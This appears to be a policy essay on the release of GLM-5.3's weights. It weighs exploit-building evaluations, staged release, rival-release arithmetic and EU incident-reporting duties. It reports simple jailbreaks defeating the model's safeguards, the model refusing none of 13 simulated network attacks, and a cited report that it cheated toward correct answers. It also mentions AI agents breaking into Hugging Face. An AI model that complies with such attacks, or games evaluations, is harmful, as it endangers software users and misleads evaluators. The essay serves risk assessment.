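Anthropic's analysis followed on September 29. The exploit test in which GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview used known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a second test, with 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. In another session, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher. The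 model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3's 12% success rate on the Chrome test is a different measure from the 54.4% score that Z.ai reported on the same benchmark. Z.ai's score evidently includes credit for partial progress, because Moonshot's Kimi K3, the obvious open rival in August, got 32.2% without achieving the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 tasks. Measured by complete exploits, the step from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3 seems to have been from nothing to an ability close to that of a model Anthropic had restricted. A marginal-risk test that used the benchmark's headline score would have made that step look smaller.

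Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards on Z.ai's model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, and its hosted safeguards presumably include filters that a developer cannot enforce once a model is downloaded. The comparison is therefore partly between hosting a model and releasing it for download. It is still directly relevant to the release decision, because Z.ai could have kept its own filters in force by continuing to host the model.

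Irregular, an AI security company, tested the official GLM-5.3 weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages, and the model refused none of them, even without a jailbreak. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 moved between machines, built new routes through the networks and repaired its own scripts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

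Irregular also reported that, in tests on open-source programs with deliberately added flaws, code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. The remembered code gave an early clue in some runs and only supported what the model had already found in others. Some of the model's ability to find flaws in familiar code may therefore not carry over to a company's private software.

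### What two weeks could have revealed

None of these evaluations was public when Z.ai released the weights. Japan's AI Safety Institute published another on October 30. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute rated the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's.

| Evaluator | Results public by | Days after the weights |
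|---|---|---|
| CAISI | September 17 | 20 |
| Anthropic | September 29 | 32 |
| Irregular | October 29 | 62 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | October 30 | 63 |

The dates show when the results became public, not how long the tests took. Some of the evaluators would surely have been quicker with early access and a deadline, and the most important findings could have come within two weeks. Anthropic's browser session lasted a day, and a small team can try simple jailbreaks on an API in an afternoon. Z.ai had ample opportunity to discover that its safeguards were weak and that the model could build complete exploits. Outsiders cannot tell whether it found this out and released the model anyway, or never looked hard enough.

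Two weeks was much too short to observe misuse. Vetted partners can show what a model can do, but they don't represent the criminals who might misuse it. The public API would have attracted some abusers, and Z.ai could have watched them. But after Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign, it needed ten days to investigate. If Z.ai had noticed a similar campaign a week after launch, a ten-day investigation would have ended on August 31, three days after the weights came out.

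The announced date made this worse. A careful attacker who knew he could have a private copy in two weeks had little reason to use the hosted model and leave a log on Z.ai's servers. Seeing little misuse during those two weeks would therefore have been weak evidence that few people wanted to misuse the model. A developer that wants to learn from a hosted stage should make it longer and not promise when, or whether, it will release the weights.

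The two weeks also left too little time for many repairs. Programmers would have had to fix about 174 flaws a day to get through all 2,436, though Z.ai may have reported some of them earlier. Fasano and colleagues report that the organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but those organizations had months to work on them.

Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of staged access, which was better than publishing the weights on the first day. But the last stage is hard to justify by their own zones. They say that the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives modification, and Irregular met no refusals even from the unmodified model. Completing an evaluation does not mean that the model passed it. Z.ai could reply that existing open models had already made much of the danger available, or that the benefit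 to defenders outweighed the rest, but it would then have to explain why the gain in complete exploits did not matter.

### Restrict, release, stage or own

On August 17, OpenAI president Greg Brockman linked to Z.ai's launch page for GLM-5.3 and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai still had 11 days to reconsider releasing the weights. People had reasons to be skeptical of the warning, since OpenAI sells the hosted alternative and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier, but neither fact makes the warning wrong.

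The argument for withholding weights applies to few models. OpenAI and Anthropic make organizations register before using their most capable hacking models. Someone who wants similar restrictions on open weights can accept the release of nearly every model on Hugging Face and object only to the most capable. The argument is strongest where one attack could do great harm and defenders cannot adapt quickly. It is weakest for ordinary fraud, since older models already write good phishing emails.

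Saxe puts more weight on equipping defenders. He expects private use of models like GLM-5.2 to let one criminal manage a team of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. Uren, writing in Lawfare, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems. They are right that the defensive work has to happen whatever Z.ai or OpenAI decides, but the timing of a release still matters because that work does more good if it happens before attackers have the model. Companies can also give defenders hosted access without releasing the weights.

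Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. Releasing a model in stages makes sense when its danger is uncertain, if the developer can learn something during the stages and is willing to stop. Outsiders must also trust the developer a good deal, because they mostly see the timetable and not the evidence. Publishing the results of each stage would help.

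Others want open weights because nobody can take them away. Vonk argues that a model on one's own machine cannot disappear, change price or change its behavior without the owner's consent, but he acknowledges that GLM-5.3 gives criminals the same security. The Fable 5 shutdown makes losing access a reasonable worry, especially for companies outside the United States.

This is a good argument for having capable open models, but not for publishing every model. A hospital that depends on a downloaded model for its records keeps that model whether or not the newest hacking model is open, and very few users need the ability to build browser exploits. The argument is stronger for a company's security staff, who may need that ability just when a provider refuses it. Registered access with firm promises of service might satisfy some of them, but those who fear the provider's government would still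 want the weights.

### If a rival will release anyway

A developer may agree that its model is dangerous and still argue that holding it back is pointless because a competitor is about to publish an equally capable one. This argument holds only if a competitor is likely to publish such a model and will do so soon.

Suppose open access to such a model causes 10 units of harm a month, and a rival has a 70% chance of publishing an equivalent model in four months. If the developer holds back, the expected harm over the next year is 0.7 × 8 × 10 = 56 units. If it publishes now, the harm is 120 units, so the release adds 64. If instead the rival is certain to publish in one month, holding back still results in 110 units of harm, so the release adds only 10. The rival's plans can excuse a release in the second case but not in the first.

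In late August 2026, no other company's open-weight model had a record at building complete exploits comparable to that of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a comparably strong hacking model, 68 days after GLM-5.3's release. If Moonshot would have published anyway, Z.ai could have given defenders about ten more weeks to prepare by waiting. But Z.ai's release may have made Moonshot freer to publish. Each company can cite the other's releases to justify its own, so that both release models neither would have released alone.

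The argument that someone else will soon release an equally good open model also weakens the case for publishing. If that is true, users gain little from the developer's own model apart from more competition and perhaps a better licence. A developer who discounts the harms of release because of the rival's model should, in fairness, discount the benefits too.

None of this helps a developer that expects to lose customers if it waits. By late June, when GLM-5.2 was attracting attention, Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% from their January listing. A company in that position is under pressure to keep publishing. Common rules for the strongest models would reduce the pressure, because a company that waited would know its competitors had to wait too.

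### Reporting incidents the developer cannot see

Laws that require developers to report harm depend on developers finding out about it. Tse and colleagues note that the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act requires providers of openly licensed general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for very widespread harm, to track and report serious incidents. Providers must also evaluate the models, test them against attack and protect them from theft, all of which they can do before release. But a developer cannot report an incident it never hears about, and any deadline that runs from when it learns of an incident may never start.

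The duty can require the developer to look for misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring altered versions on public sites, sharing warnings with other companies, and studying the abuse of similar hosted models, since people probably misuse downloaded models in some of the same ways. A developer can also ask hosts to pass on what they find and give victims a contact address. Z.ai's licence already requires the largest hosts to undergo a security review, and a future version could also require them to report serious incidents.

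Developers would still not hear about many attacks. Suppose victims recognize the use of AI in 30% of attacks, identify the model in 20% of those, and tell its developer in half of the cases where they identify it. Developers would then hear of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3% of attacks. These rates are invented, but the 20% may be too high, given that Hugging Face had trouble identifying its attacker's model in July.

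The Code also moves some duties to people who alter a model. Anyone whose changes significantly affect a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the altered version. This makes sense for a company that fine-tunes GLM-5.3 and sells the result, because the company can be traced through its customers, records and address. An anonymous person who uploads a version without refusals might meet the same definition but will not file reports. Tse and colleagues say that responsibility is still unsettled when somebody modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

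When a report of misuse does arrive, the developer can warn likely victims and share what it has learned with platforms and defenders. The report can be more useful for deciding whether to release the next model. If it shows that the last release was a mistake, the developer can still keep the next model on its own servers.
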